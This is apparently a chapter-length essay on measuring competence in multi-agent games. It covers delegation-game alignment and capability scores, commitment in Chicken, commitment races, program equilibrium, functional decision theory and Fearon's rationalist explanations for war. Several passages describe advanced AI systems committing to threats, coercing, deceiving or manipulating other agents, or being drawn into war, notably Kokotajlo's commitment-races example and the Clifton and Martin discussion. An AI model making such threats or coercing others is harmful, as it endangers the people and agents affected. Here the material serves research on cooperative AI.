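An outsider may do better if it can first watch the group's members play with each other. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) study this case in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, assuming that each agent knows only its own payoffs. Members of a group can use their opening moves to tell each other their payoffs, and then play the equilibrium they have agreed on for that combination of payoffs.

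How much watching helps depends on which conditions the group meets:

- **Consistent but not compatible.** Even unlimited observation may not help. Members may have settled into inefficient play with one another, so there is no good joint behaviour to learn from.
- **Compatible but not consistent.** A member may punish a single mistake forever. The outsider has to imitate the group perfectly for the whole game.
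- **Both.** The outsider can imitate a member for a while and then rely on its partner to respond sensibly.

Openings are costly to learn. If each player has N moves and the opening lasts k rounds, there are N^(2k) possible openings, and the outsider must have seen most of them to be reasonably sure of a correct reply. With two moves and ten rounds, that is about a million. (The paper's proof ends with N^(3k), but there aren't that many openings to see.)

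For groups that meet both conditions, Loftin and colleagues propose a strategy called *imitate-then-commit*. The outsider imitates a member for the first T₁ rounds. It then uses the play so far to work out a strategy, and sticks to it. The partner's best response to this strategy would earn the partner at least as much as it has been getting. A consistent partner will come close to that payoff.

The number of observations this needs grows with N^(2(T₁+1)), so it depends on the length of the imitation phase, not the whole game. With N = 2 moves and T₁ = 10, this factor is about 4 million. If imitation lasted throughout a 100-round game, the factor would have 61 digits. But T₁ has to be long enough for members to reach a good average payoff. If they earn nothing during a ten-round opening, it takes 100 rounds to bring the average loss down to 10%, so T₁ must be 100 and the factor again has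 61 digits. The result is more useful for understanding what makes a group hard to join than for learning how to join one.

Its standard of success is low *altruistic regret*, which measures how much less the partner earns than in the undominated equilibrium that is worst for the partner. In Chicken, that equilibrium gives the partner 1. A driver that always yields meets this standard because its partner can earn 4, but so does a driver that always dares, once its partner has learned to yield and gets 1. Low altruistic regret therefore guarantees the partner very little in Chicken, and it doesn't measure how well the agent achieves its own aims.

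### Delegation games

Compatibility compares agents with equilibria, which may all be worse than what the agents could achieve together. Sourbut and colleagues use the best possible joint outcome as the standard, and grade individual and joint skill from 0 to 1. They study *delegation games*, in which several people (the principals) each send one machine (the agent) to act for them. The principals have one table of payoffs and the agents have another, and only the agents choose moves.

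The paper uses four measures:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. The calculation first shifts and rescales both tables so that tables expressing the same preferences become identical. If the distance between them is then d, alignment is 1 − d/2.
- **Individual capability** is the share of the attainable payoff range that an agent achieves, as in the score for best responses.
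- **Collective alignment** is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's rescaled payoffs and a table representing the group's joint welfare. Agents with stronger preferences count for more.
- **Collective capability** grades the joint welfare that the agents reach.

The last measure builds on the *price of anarchy*, which compares the best possible joint welfare with that of the worst Nash equilibrium. (It is usually a ratio, but Sourbut and colleagues use the difference.) Taking the worst equilibrium means that the measure also counts losses from settling on a bad equilibrium, even when all the agents want the same thing. Let w_max be the best joint welfare, w_NE that of the worst equilibrium, and w_ε the lowest joint welfare among strategies in which each agent responds as well as its individual capability implies. Collective capability CC is then the largest number between 0 and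 1 for which

w ≥ w_ε + CC · (w_max − w_NE)

where w is the joint welfare the agents achieve. If they all respond perfectly, w_ε equals w_NE, so 0 means they do no better than the worst equilibrium and 1 means they reach the best outcome. Sourbut and colleagues don't ask how the agents manage it. They might use promises, communication, norms or institutions.

The paper sets five requirements for these measures:

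1. Alignment and capability, both individual and collective, can occur in any combination.
2. Alignment between two players is perfect only if they have identical preferences, and zero only if their preferences are exactly opposite. Collective alignment is perfect only if all preferences are identical.
3. Agents with full capability reach the highest joint welfare for themselves, and if they are also perfectly aligned with their principals, for the principals too.
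4. If a group is perfectly aligned, one outcome gives every member its highest payoff.
5. Rescaling payoffs doesn't change the individual measures if it preserves each player's preferences, or the collective measures if it preserves the ranking of outcomes by joint welfare.

The measures don't fully meet the third requirement. Full capability and perfect individual alignment guarantee an outcome that is Pareto efficient for the principals, but not necessarily one with the highest joint welfare. Suppose one principal cares ten times as much about the outcome as another, while their agents' payoffs are on equal scales. The agents will then give both sides equal weight, although the principals' joint welfare would favour the first. To prove that joint welfare is also maximised, Sourbut and colleagues have to assume that every principal's payoffs have the same size relative to its agent's.

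### What limits the loss

The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on how much joint welfare the principals lose. If W is their joint welfare and W_max the highest they could have, then

W_max − W ≤ (4K/n) · Σ_i M_i (1 − IA_i) + r · [(w_NE − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w_max − w_NE)] + R

The first term is the loss from agents that want something different from what their principals want. IA_i is the individual alignment of agent i, M_i measures the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance between payoffs. The term in square brackets is the agents' own loss. It has one part for individual errors and one for failing to cooperate, and r converts it to the principals' scale. R accounts for agents that weigh the principals wrongly against each other, and it is zero if r is the right conversion rate for every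 pair.

A second bound limits how much welfare is lost to conflicting interests. This loss is the gap between the best joint welfare and the welfare if everybody could have their favourite outcome at once, and it is at most a multiple of 1 minus collective alignment. In Chicken the gap is 1, since each driver gets 4 from its favourite outcome and the best joint welfare is 3. With the distance measure from the paper's simulations, collective alignment is about 0.33 and the bound is about 2.1.

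Alignment and individual skill are not enough to prevent large losses. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents may want exactly what their principals want and best respond to each other, yet lose almost all the joint welfare available. The same can happen when the two agents' preferences are nearly identical. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a sum of money and both receive the lower one, except that the player who named the higher sum pays a small bonus to the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest possible sum. As the number of possible sums grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the share of welfare lost approaches 100%.

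Small individual errors can be just as damaging. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any error size, however small, there is a game in which agents that respond perfectly get the best possible outcome, while agents that make errors of that size may get close to the worst. For example, suppose two agents each choose A, B or C:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B or C |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 100 | 1 |
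| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 0.99 |
| **Agent plays C** | 0 | 0 |

Playing A is always best, and two agents that do so get 100 each. If both play B, each gets 0.99. The most either could have got against B is 1, so each has an individual capability of 0.99, but they have lost 99% of the joint welfare. The individual score doesn't reflect this loss because it is calculated with the other agent's move held fixed, and each agent's choice of B has already cut the most the other could earn from 100 to 1.

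Many games are less sensitive to mistakes. If all nearly optimal play is close to a true equilibrium, small errors can cause only a limited loss. We can therefore infer little about a group from a high average score for individual skill unless we also know how sensitive the game is to mistakes.

### Simulations and estimates from data

Sourbut and colleagues tested these relationships on randomly generated games. In one set of simulations, they varied one measure from 0 to 1 and held the others at 0.9, using 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. They then averaged the principals' welfare over the outcomes that fitted the chosen scores.

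Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and for other fixed values, although the bounds became looser in larger games. These simulations contain no agents that reason or learn. Part of the positive relationship follows from the definitions, because the researchers chose outcomes using the capability scores, which include the agents' joint welfare. The simulations are more useful for showing how tight the bounds are than as evidence about real agents.

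In practice, an evaluator would have to estimate the scores from observed behaviour. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate if the evaluator can see the payoffs, because they can compare the principal's payoff with the agent's in each observed outcome. Capability is harder to estimate because it depends on outcomes that didn't happen. If two agents always reach the same outcome, the data don't show whether they could have done better or worse.

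Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that payoffs are never negative and that the evaluator sees the agents act both alone and together. Dividing the lowest joint welfare observed by the highest then gives an upper limit on collective capability, and a similar ratio bounds individual capability. Using samples from 100 random games of various sizes, they found alignment far easier to infer than capability. The upper limit on collective capability may reveal little. In Chicken, if one driver always dares and the other always yields, the lowest and highest joint welfare observed are both 2.5, so the limit is 1, the same as for two drivers who always yield.

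### The scores in Chicken

Sourbut and colleagues don't analyse Chicken, but one can apply their definitions to it. The best joint welfare is 3. The worst equilibrium is the one in which each driver yields half the time, with a joint welfare of 2. If we take the individual scores from the same play as the joint result, we get:

| Play | Individual capability of each | Joint welfare | Collective capability |
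|---|---|---|---|
| Each yields half the time | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One dares, the other yields | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Both yield | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both dare | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row seems reasonable because both drivers did as well as they could against each other, and the pair got halfway from the worst equilibrium to the best outcome. The pair's loss of 0.5 is also exactly what the paper's bound allows if each driver is its own principal.

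The third row is a problem because the best joint result gives both drivers an individual capability of 0. No play in Chicken achieves full capability of both kinds, yet the paper's first requirement is that any combination be possible, and its third describes agents that have both in full.

Sourbut and colleagues avoid this by treating individual capability as something agents bring to the game, separate from how they play when they cooperate. In their worked example, two cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, but their joint welfare is highest if they take different roads. They give the cars individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective capability of 0.5 before working out which joint strategies are possible. The simulations follow the same order. Applied to Chicken, they would select mutual yielding for two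 drivers with maximum individual and collective capability.

The method for estimating capability suggests reading the individual score as the result of testing each driver alone, against moves that don't depend on its own. A driver has full individual capability if it dares against a driver sure to yield and yields to one sure to dare. If two such drivers both yield when they meet, they also have full collective capability, which is consistent with their individual scores. This reading is better, although the formal definition takes an agent's capability from its strategy in the game itself.

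This reading has a drawback when two capable drivers misjudge each other and crash. Joint welfare is then 0, which is below the scale's minimum because a collective capability of 0 corresponds to a joint welfare of 2. One can still score the pair's strategies by their average result, because the mixed equilibrium includes a crash a quarter of the time. But two drivers that reliably crash would have no valid score.

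Sourbut and colleagues mention that the conflict can also be removed by treating the ability to cooperate as part of the game. If drivers could sign a binding agreement to yield, signing would be one of their moves, and they would no longer be playing ordinary Chicken. On this view, defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and agents that were better at cooperating wouldn't be in one. They don't adopt this approach because it would mix the agents' skill at working together with how far their interests agree.

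The collective score also depends on choices that do not affect the individual score. If only equilibria without chance moves are counted, as in the simulations, the worst equilibrium has a joint welfare of 2.5, and the pair scores 0 instead of 0.5 when one driver dares and the other yields. Multiplying Row's payoffs by ten has an even larger effect: the pair then scores 1 if Row dares and Column yields, 0 if Column dares and Row yields, and about 0.7 if both yield.

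### Who gets the credit

Even with an agreed scale, collective capability is a property of the group. If one driver dares, the other yields, and the pair scores 0.5, we can't tell from the score how much each driver contributed. A natural approach is to replace one driver with another and see how joint welfare changes. If welfare would have been lower with the replacement, the original driver gets credit for the difference.

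The answer depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | Credit to the darer | Credit to the yielder |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Always dares | 0 | 2.5 |

If the usual driver is a darer, the yielder deserves all the credit for preventing a crash. But if the usual driver is a yielder, the yielder did nothing special and the darer made things worse. Choosing a replacement is much like choosing a population, so the problem of which population to choose remains even after separating joint skill from individual skill. Averaging the joint results over many partners, as contests such as Concordia do with payoffs, wouldn't remove it either.

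The yielder gets more credit than the darer whichever replacement we choose, although its payoff is 1 and the darer's is 4. Credit for a good joint outcome is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent achieves its own aims. It measures competence only for an agent that cares about joint welfare, and such an agent would have different payoffs from those in the table.

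## Does the power to commit count as competence?

A player can get the darer's payoff of 4 in Chicken without good judgement. Suppose Row throws its steering wheel out of the window, so it can no longer swerve, and Column sees this. Column, a flexible reasoner, works out what Row will do and picks the best reply, which is to yield. Row gets 4 and Column gets 1, although Row has fewer options and doesn't need to think.

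Row has made a *commitment*, meaning it has bound itself in advance to a course of action in a way others can see. Definitions of competence differ on whether this makes Row more competent. Column is at least as competent as Row if competence means choosing well given what the others do, but Row is clearly more competent if it means having others respond well to you.

### The value of fewer options

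Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) makes the classic argument that weakness can be an advantage. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe the buyer would refuse to pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse.

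Schelling concludes that intelligence, skill in debate and wealth don't always help in bargaining and can even hurt the bargainer. If a man at the door threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10, he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look that obstinate. A threat also fails against somebody too unintelligent to understand it. Schelling adds in *The Art of Commitment* that it doesn't always help to be, or to seem, fully rational.

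Schelling notes that one can still claim the more skilful bargainer always wins, but only by defining skill as whatever wins. Competence would have the same problem if we measured it purely by payoff. Anything that raised an agent's payoff would then count as competence, even bloodshot eyes that make a threat more believable.

The buyer did need some skill to think of the bet and make it hard to undo, because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. But whether a buyer can bind himself depends on who he is, where he lives and whether the courts enforce bets. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind the members of one cult absolutely and nobody else. A member has an advantage over any outsider just by belonging. It seems right to credit an agent for choosing to commit when it had the choice, and to treat the commitments available to it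 as part of its circumstances.

### How the definitions score the two drivers

To compare the definitions, suppose that two committed drivers always crash, while two flexible drivers play the mixed equilibrium and expect 2 each. The scores are then:

| Measure | Committed driver | Flexible driver |
|---|---|---|
| Best response when the two meet | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff guaranteed against any opponent | 0 | 1 |
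| Average payoff if 90% of drivers are flexible | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Average payoff if 20% of drivers are flexible | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Individual capability when the two meet | 1 | 1 |
| Collective capability when the two meet | 0.5 for the pair | 0.5 for the pair |

The best-response score doesn't distinguish between the drivers. If Row never had a steering wheel, it had no alternative, and its score is 0/0. Worst-case standards favour the flexible driver. The flexible driver also has no external regret, since it always picks the best reply to what it sees, whereas the committed driver loses 1 per round against an opponent that always dares.

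Either driver can have the higher population average. If a share f of the population is flexible, a committed driver averages 4f and a flexible one averages 1 + f, so the committed driver does better when f is more than a third. Both drivers have the same individual capability, collective capability and best-response scores. Powers and Shoham's conditions favour the flexible driver, because a committed driver gets 0 against a copy of itself and can't guarantee its security value.

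The best-response score also depends on what we take Row's strategy to be. If Row always commits, Column should yield. But suppose Row can predict Column and throws out its wheel only if Column would yield. A Column that would refuse to yield then never faces a committed Row and expects 2 from the mixed equilibrium, while a Column that would yield gets 1, so refusing is now the best response. A Column that sees Row has thrown out its wheel may not know which kind of Row it is facing.

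### Commitment races

Committing is less attractive when both drivers can do it. Suppose each must decide whether to commit before it learns what the other has done. If the other commits with probability q, committing earns 4(1 − q) on average. Waiting earns 1 if the other commits and 2 if it doesn't, an average of 2 − q. Committing is better when q is below 2/3.

In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each commits with probability 2/3, so both commit 4/9 of the time. Each expects a payoff of 4/3, compared with 2 if neither could commit. Schelling describes the same danger for people who bargain by letter. Each may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no sale.

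Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about risks from AI, argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this danger is general. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their present incentives came about. Such agents make threats whenever they expect them to work, and give in whenever resisting would leave them worse off. Each therefore gains by committing before the other does. An agent is late if it already knows about the other's commitment when it chooses, regardless of which one commits first in clock time. Each agent does better by committing early, while it still knows little, even though the group would do better if its members learned more first.

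In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to resist and punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than you would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into war.

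The two rules can clash. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide, and A has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A $33.33 and B $66.67, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their demands total $116.67, and neither will accept less.

Kokotajlo answers three objections:

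- **Clever agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments.** He replies that the pressure is to commit before they have had time to work out which commitments are better.
- **Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people.** He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program could do so by changing its own code. People also worry about their reputations, which may restrain powerful AI systems less.
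- **An agent that rushed into commitments would fall for other silly arguments too, and so be harmless.** He hopes so but would not rely on it.

He holds the whole argument tentatively, and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating. Not looking does protect an agent from giving in, as Schelling observed of a bargainer known to be out of reach of messages. But if both sides refuse to look, they are back in the game where each commits without knowing what the other has done.

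### Programs that read each other

Throwing out the steering wheel commits a driver to the same move against everyone, but a commitment can also depend on what the other agent has committed to. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program to play for it, and the programs can read each other's code. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose their programs.

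Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Tennenholtz's program works as follows:

1. Compare the other player's program with this one.
2. If the two texts are the same, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player that submits anything else meets a defector and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game has only one round. (Preston McAfee had already described such a program in 1984.) A player's payoff now depends on its program's text as well as its move. Against Tennenholtz's program, a program that always cooperates makes the same move as a copy would, but gets 0 because its text is different.

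Tennenholtz generalises this to any game with finitely many moves. The players' programs contain an agreed strategy for each player. If one player's program differs from the agreed text, the others punish that player by playing the strategies that hold their payoff as low as possible. He proves that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that independent strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least what they would get under punishment.

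If both drivers in Chicken submit the program "yield if the texts match, otherwise dare", both yield and get 3. A driver who switches to a different program faces an opponent who dares, and can then get at most 1, by yielding. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, whereas no equilibrium of ordinary Chicken gives both drivers 3. But the outcome that gives Row 4 and Column 1 is also a program equilibrium.

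The prisoner's dilemma also has lopsided equilibria. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes one in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player gets 1.8 and the second gets 3.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would always defect if the first submitted any other program. Conditional commitments can therefore sustain exploitation as well as good joint outcomes.

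### A more robust program

Cooperation is fragile when it depends on comparing the programs' texts. Two programs with the same rule will defect against each other if one has an extra space or puts the rule's clauses in a different order. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the same thing happens if one program is written in C++ and the other in Python.

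It might seem better to run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each has to run the other before it can answer, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves the problem by adding a small random element:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

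When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. At each step, the simulated program has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating further, and the others then copy that move. If ε is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. The program resembles tit-for-tat, except that the earlier rounds happen only in simulation.

If one player switches to a program that always defects, that player gets 1 + 3ε on average (1.15 when ε is 5%) instead of 3. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives 2/3 as the largest ε for which two copies are in equilibrium, which is the value at which a defector also gets 3.

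Because the program responds to what the other program does, differences in spacing or programming language no longer matter. The 2022 note shows that it even cooperates with programs that work on a different principle, which is to cooperate when they can prove that the other program will. Tennenholtz's program defects in all of these cases.

The new program also cooperates with a naive cooperator, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 3 when defecting would earn 4. Oesterheld isn't sure that this apparent lapse in competence is a real one. The other player may have chosen at random between the naive cooperator and a program that cooperates only with those that treat naive cooperators well. An agent running inside the second program's simulation can't tell that the naive cooperator isn't its real opponent.

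Games with three or more players are harder because a program that simulates two others, which each simulate two more, can start new simulations faster than the old ones end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that simulations end together. They prove that without this shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

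### Opponents that punish one agent

If opponents can react to an agent's program, no agent does best against every opponent. For any agent A in Chicken, an opponent could run the program "if the other program is A, dare; otherwise yield". Against this opponent, A gets at most 1, whereas any other program that dares gets 4. Policy regret had a similar problem with an opponent that forever punished the agent's first move. The opponent in Chicken is worse for A, because A can't escape the punishment by choosing a different move.

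One response is to exclude such opponents as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use this idea in *Functional Decision Theory* to defend the theory of rational choice named in the title. Under that theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other agents' predictions of what it will do.

They illustrate the theory with a blackmailer who holds a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Somebody who considers only the effects of paying will pay when the blackmail letter arrives, since $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000, and this makes them a good target. Somebody who follows functional decision theory would refuse even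 after receiving the letter, so the blackmailer rarely targets them.

If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The two are equal at an error rate of 0.1%. (The paper states that the agent should pay at 0.011%, but this seems to be a misprint for 0.11%, since 0.011% is below the break-even rate.) An agent that refuses is like a Column that would rather crash than give in, facing a Row that commits only when it expects Column to give in. The agent needs no special device to bind itself, because its way of reasoning has the same effect as a commitment.

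Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every problem, since a mind reader could always reward only the followers of a rival theory. They therefore limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma it faces. They have not found a problem that seems fair to them in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival, but they admit they have no formal definition of fairness.

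A footnote in the paper explains one obstacle. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses and other agents may win. Intuitively, we should compare Fiona's result with that of another agent who has to act differently from its own copy, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to set up such comparisons in general. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says most people probably agree that outcomes should depend on behaviour, but that this condition isn't enough.

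Filan raises a related puzzle. "If the programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect" and "If the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" express the same rule. But each program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so the two behave differently against the same opponents. A test based only on behaviour would classify them as two kinds of agent.

The line is even harder to draw when the opponents are agents with their own reasons. Tennenholtz's program reacts to the other program's text, so it creates an unfair problem by this definition, even though rational players could submit it in equilibrium. A driver that yields only to people who have crashed before also creates an unfair problem, because it reacts to behaviour in earlier dilemmas. But what an agent is and what it has done are both evidence of what it will do next. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten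 to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it needs to protect its reputation for later accidents.

If we excluded every such reaction, our definition of competence would leave out reputation, which matters in most repeated dealings. Fairness is more useful for comparing theories of choice on invented puzzles, where the puzzle-setter needs no motive. To measure competence among real agents, it seems better to weight opponents by how common they are. An opponent that punishes A for no reason then counts for little unless A is likely to meet it, and one that avoids A for a good reason counts in full.

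### Cooperation and coercion

An agent's skill at commitment can also harm the group. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin point out that the same skills can serve cooperation and coercion. Understanding other agents helps in reaching agreements, but it also makes it easier to deceive and manipulate them. An agent that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to a threat. The blackmailer has to predict her victim's behavior, much as Oesterheld's program has to predict its partner's.

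In Chicken, the effect of being able to commit depends on who has the ability and what they can commit to:

| Commitments available | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mixed equilibrium) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only Row can commit to daring | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both can commit to daring, without seeing the other's choice first | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Both submit "yield if the texts match, otherwise dare" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

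If only Row can commit, its payoff doubles and Column's halves. Joint welfare rises slightly, but only because the mixed equilibrium includes so many crashes. If the drivers had been yielding to each other instead, Row's commitment would have raised its own payoff from 3 to 4 and lowered joint welfare from 3 to 2.5. A score for private gain and a score for joint welfare would then move in opposite directions.

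Clifton and Martin want the Foundation to promote skills that reliably improve joint welfare, rather than skills that are just as useful for coercion. Identifying such skills requires measuring them, and Clifton and Martin say their work on this is at an early stage. Conditional commitment looks like a better candidate than the power to bind oneself to daring, since it can give each driver a payoff of 3. But a driver could also use it to demand that the other always yield, so a test would have to record which agreements an agent proposes as well as whether it can keep them.

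## Is costly conflict always a failure of competence?

A crash in Chicken is worse for both drivers than any other outcome, but whether it shows that at least one of them drove badly depends on the definition of competence. Competent agents avoid wasteful conflict by definition if competence includes collective capability, a group's skill at reaching good joint outcomes. If competence means choosing well as an individual, whether competent agents avoid such conflict is a question of fact. For example, two drivers who each yield half the time are best responding to each other, yet they crash in a quarter of their meetings.

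The argument that capable agents will settle their disputes can easily confuse two meanings of "capable". Its premises are that fighting destroys things both sides value and that capable agents don't waste what they could keep. The second premise is true by definition if "capable" means good at reaching efficient outcomes, but then we can't call an agent capable until we have seen it deal with others, however well it plans and predicts. It is therefore a mistake to accept the premise by definition and then apply it to agents that have only shown they can plan and predict.

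Anyone who says that two parties can't have been so brilliant because they went to war is defining competence to include avoiding costly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* uses the phrase "cooperative competence", which helps to distinguish the ability to cooperate from other kinds of competence.

### A dispute over 100

Suppose two parties dispute something worth 100. If they fight, each loses 10 whatever the outcome and has an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. Any split that gives each more than 40 is better for both than fighting.

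Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses a similar example with costs of $20. Fearon proves that such splits always exist if fighting is costly, neither party likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the stakes as finely as they want. The puzzle is why rational parties would fail to agree on one.

They may disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 0.8, fighting seems worth 70 to each. Together they demand at least 140, so no split satisfies both. More generally, if the parties estimate their own chances at p_A and p_B and have costs c_A and c_B, an acceptable split exists only when

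p_A + p_B ≤ 1 + (c_A + c_B)/100

If two parties dispute a prize worth 100 and conflict would cost each of them 10, they can settle only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to at most 1.2. They can still agree on an even split if each expects to win with probability 0.6, but not if each expects to win with probability 0.65.

Two opponents can't both have a 0.8 chance of winning, but both can arrive at that estimate without reasoning badly. Suppose 40% of parties have a secret weapon. A party with the weapon always beats one without it, and all other fights are even. An armed party that knows only this should put its chance of winning at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. When two armed parties meet, both therefore estimate 0.8, although each has a 0.5 chance.

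Fearon argues that private information is not enough to explain a war, because each party should realise that the other may know something it doesn't, and both could gain by sharing what they know. The parties must also have a reason to lie. In the example, unarmed parties would claim to have the weapon if the claim earned them a larger share. Any system of claims that always prevented fighting would therefore have to give unarmed parties as much, on average, as armed ones. An armed party needs at least 70 on average, because it could attack at the outset instead. Both parties would then have to average at least 70, which is impossible with only 100 to divide.

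Skilful negotiation can't remove this risk unless the parties can prove what they say. If two armed parties inspected each other's arsenals, both would lower their estimates to 0.5, and they could again agree on any split between 40 and 60.

### Fearon's three explanations

Private information can also cause a war when the parties agree about their relative strength. Suppose two parties dispute a prize worth 100, and both know that the odds are even. One makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether fighting would cost the other 10 or 30. The other would accept 40 if its cost is 10, and 20 if its cost is 30. An offer of 40 leaves the proposer a certain 60. An offer of 20 leaves it 80 if the other accepts, and otherwise leads to a fight worth 40 to the proposer. If there is a 20% chance that the other's cost is 10, the low offer is worth 72 on average, so the proposer does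 better by making it, even though it will lead to a fight one time in five.

Fearon gives two historical examples. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and revealing Japan's war plans would have made the plans less effective. In July 1914, German leaders dismissed Russian warnings as bluster. Governments can make a warning more believable by mobilising troops, but mobilising can itself make war more likely. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but we can't infer from two chosen examples how often it causes wars.

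**Inability to commit** can cause a war even when neither party has any secrets. Suppose A and B divide 100 every year for three years. If they fight, each loses 10 and the winner gets everything from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.5 this year and 0.9 from next year. An even split every year would give each party 150, whereas fighting now gives each 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. But A can break a promise to split evenly once it is stronger. In the second year, fighting would be worth only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 to B, so A would have to leave B only 10 for the last two years. Even if A gives B all of the first year's 100, B gets only 110 from peace, which is less than the 140 from fighting, so B attacks now. As Fearon points out, the declining side fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, rather than a later attack.

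An advantage from striking first can have the same effect. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, a surprise attack is worth 55 to either side. A settlement would then have to give each side at least 55, or 110 in total, to remove the reason to attack.

**Indivisible stakes** are Fearon's third explanation, which he finds less convincing. Two princes can't each have half a throne, but one could pay the other, or they could draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out building contracts among families.

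*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that this third explanation is a case of the second, inability to commit. In the dispute over 100, an even lottery is worth 50 to each party, which is better than the 40 from fighting. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and could still get 40 by fighting. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a version in which two countries let a war simulator they both trust decide who gets the territory. They would avoid the losses of a real war, but the loser would again have to accept the result.

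Powell also doubts that better information always brings peace. He notes that fighters usually come to understand each other's strength and resolve within a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In the late 1930s, Britain became less willing to make concessions as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell accepts that private information matters, especially early in a conflict, but the long wars are evidence against the idea that parties settle once they understand each other.

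### Conflict between advanced AI systems

The same question comes up in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Allan Dafoe coined the name *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis* for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. This is a substantive claim only if "advanced" doesn't already include being good at cooperation. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines when research on preventing conflict involving AGI would be useful. If the hypothesis is true, much of that research may be unnecessary.

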